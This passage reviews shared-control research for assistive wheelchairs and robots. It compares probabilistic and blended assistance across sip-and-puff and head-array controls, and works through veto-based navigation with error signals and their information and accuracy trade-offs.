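Users asked for help mostly at the start of a trial, when the software had the least information. They kept asking for longer when they used the head array. Some immediately switched out of the suggested mode without using it, so it didn't help them. Suggesting a mode also suits correction. After an alarm, when the chair has reset its estimate of the destination, a driver with few commands could get the right kind of help sooner if the chair suggested the most informative mode. The driver would need an extra switch if they wanted a different one.

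Their estimator also moves its goal probabilities back toward equal whenever the user sends nothing, at a rate the designer sets. In 500 simulated trips it was right 87% of the time, the same as recursive Bayesian estimation, compared with 59% for a method based on the whole path so far. This is a sensible default for a latched sip-and-puff chair, because a driver who is resting or cannot respond gradually loses assistance toward the old goal instead of appearing to agree with it.

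### Breath and head control in a simulator

Ezeh and colleagues' simulator test, which compared the distance-based blend with the joint probability method, covered both of these hardware controls. They recruited 13 able-bodied people aged 23 to 30. Three could not finish the course with the sip-and-puff tube, so the analysis covers the other ten. Each drove once with every combination of control and assistance, for about five minutes, after up to ten minutes' practice. The route ran along a corridor with several tight places and ended at a narrow door.

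| Average collisions per run | No assistance | Distance-based blend | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head array | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Sip-and-puff | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |

All four reductions were statistically significant. The joint method's lead with the tube is uncertain because the blend's results varied widely between people (the standard deviation, 14.1, was larger than the average). Neither method changed the time taken or the workload people reported.

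Preferences depended on the control device. With the tube, people rated the joint method significantly more useful than no assistance. With the head array, they preferred the blend and said they quickly became skilful with it. The researchers think the blend was easier to learn because it restricted movement less.

The joint method allows for inaccurate input only in turns. It treats straight forward and straight back as exact commands, because an earlier version that allowed a range there turned the chair when people plainly wanted to go straight. A driver using a breath tube can therefore command straight travel to oppose an unwanted turn, though the chair may still deviate if the planner detects an obstacle.

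Ezeh's thesis, *Shared Control for Wheelchair Interfaces*, extended the work to wheelchair users, in simulation and in the real world. Ezeh concludes that probabilistic shared control gives safer motion than linear blending for difficult tasks and hard-to-use controls. In the simulator test the chair never pursued a wrong destination, so the collision counts measure only how well it helped people avoid the walls while they steered.

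### Correcting every turn, or vetoing a proposal

All the methods described so far ask the user to say where to go. In *Bayesian Controller for a Novel Semi-Autonomous Navigation Concept*, Perrin, Chavarriaga and colleagues instead have the robot choose its next move, show it with a light, and carry it out unless the user objects. The user needs only one signal, meaning "wrong". The researchers wanted to eventually detect the brain response that occurs when a person notices that a machine has made an error, which Ferrez and Millán had already decoded. In the reported tests, a person pressed a key, and the vehicle was a small robot rather than a wheelchair.

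The software gives each possible move a probability based on the free space around the robot, and sets that probability to zero when the user rejects the move. In one example, forward had 77%, right 20%, stopping 2% and left 0.5%. After the user rejected forward, the software rescaled the others to 87% for right, 10% for stopping and 2% for left. A user who wanted to go left would have to reject three moves in a row. Because the software lifts each ban after a fixed time, the first rejected move might come back before a user with a slow interface had rejected the others.

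On a route through a small maze, the user had to give four objections on average, compared with six direction commands when choosing the way at every junction. A direction takes at least two bits and an objection one, so the researchers calculate that objections need a third as much information. The runs took 49.5 seconds with objections and 46.4 with directions. The researchers report no significant difference, but their published averages and spreads, over 50 runs each, imply that the three-second delay is real, though small.

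In a second test, the robot could reach the goal by two routes. Without user input, it took the longer route in 56% of runs. When the user could object once per run, it took the shorter route every time. One objection was enough because there was only one alternative.

The bit count omits the proposals the user accepts by staying silent. When the user objects by pressing a key, silence takes no effort and the software can read it as acceptance. With a BCI, the software has to decide after every proposal whether the user objected, and it can mistake silence for an objection. Suppose the route takes ten proposals, four rejected and six accepted, and the detector is right 75% of the time. All ten readings are correct in only about 6% of runs, while six direction commands read with the same accuracy are all correct in 18%. The error detector would have to be right about 84% of the time to match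 that. It may well be, since telling "wrong" from "fine" is easier than telling left from right from forward, but the tests with a key can't establish this.

Vetoing has a clear advantage in the corridor example. Suppose the chair stops before the fork, announces door A and waits, but the user wants B. If one error signal rules out A, the correction takes one decision, or three seconds, and no distance, while steering against the belief takes at least 12 seconds and 6 metres. With a 75% detector, though, the chair would also reject a quarter of its correct proposals. Requiring two signals cuts that to one in 16, but the chair then misses nearly half of the real objections. Treating each signal as 3-to-1 evidence, as the software does with steering, avoids both errors but again takes four decisions.

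A designer can also add a veto to a chair that already asks for directions. On the P300 chair, the software could show the branch it had identified and wait for an objection before turning, which would add about six seconds at every junction. The longest route anyone drove in the first task was 8.7 metres longer than the shortest, or about 43 seconds of extra driving at the chair's nominal speed of 0.2 metres per second. With a detour of that length, the wait saves time only if the chair would otherwise take the wrong branch more than about one time in seven. Since most misread commands leave the chair standing, wrong turns are that frequent only for a user whose commands the system reads correctly about half the time or less. For everyone else, it is quicker to accept an occasional detour, provided that a wrong turn only means a longer drive.

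The number of possible destinations also matters. With 24 equally likely goals, as in the 2009 simulation, a user would have to reject between 11 and 12 proposals on average. If the user instead chose among four groups at each step, three choices would be enough to identify any of the 24. A user with the six regular destinations in Taha and colleagues' model would reject two or three proposals on average, and fewer once the software had learned where they usually go at that hour.
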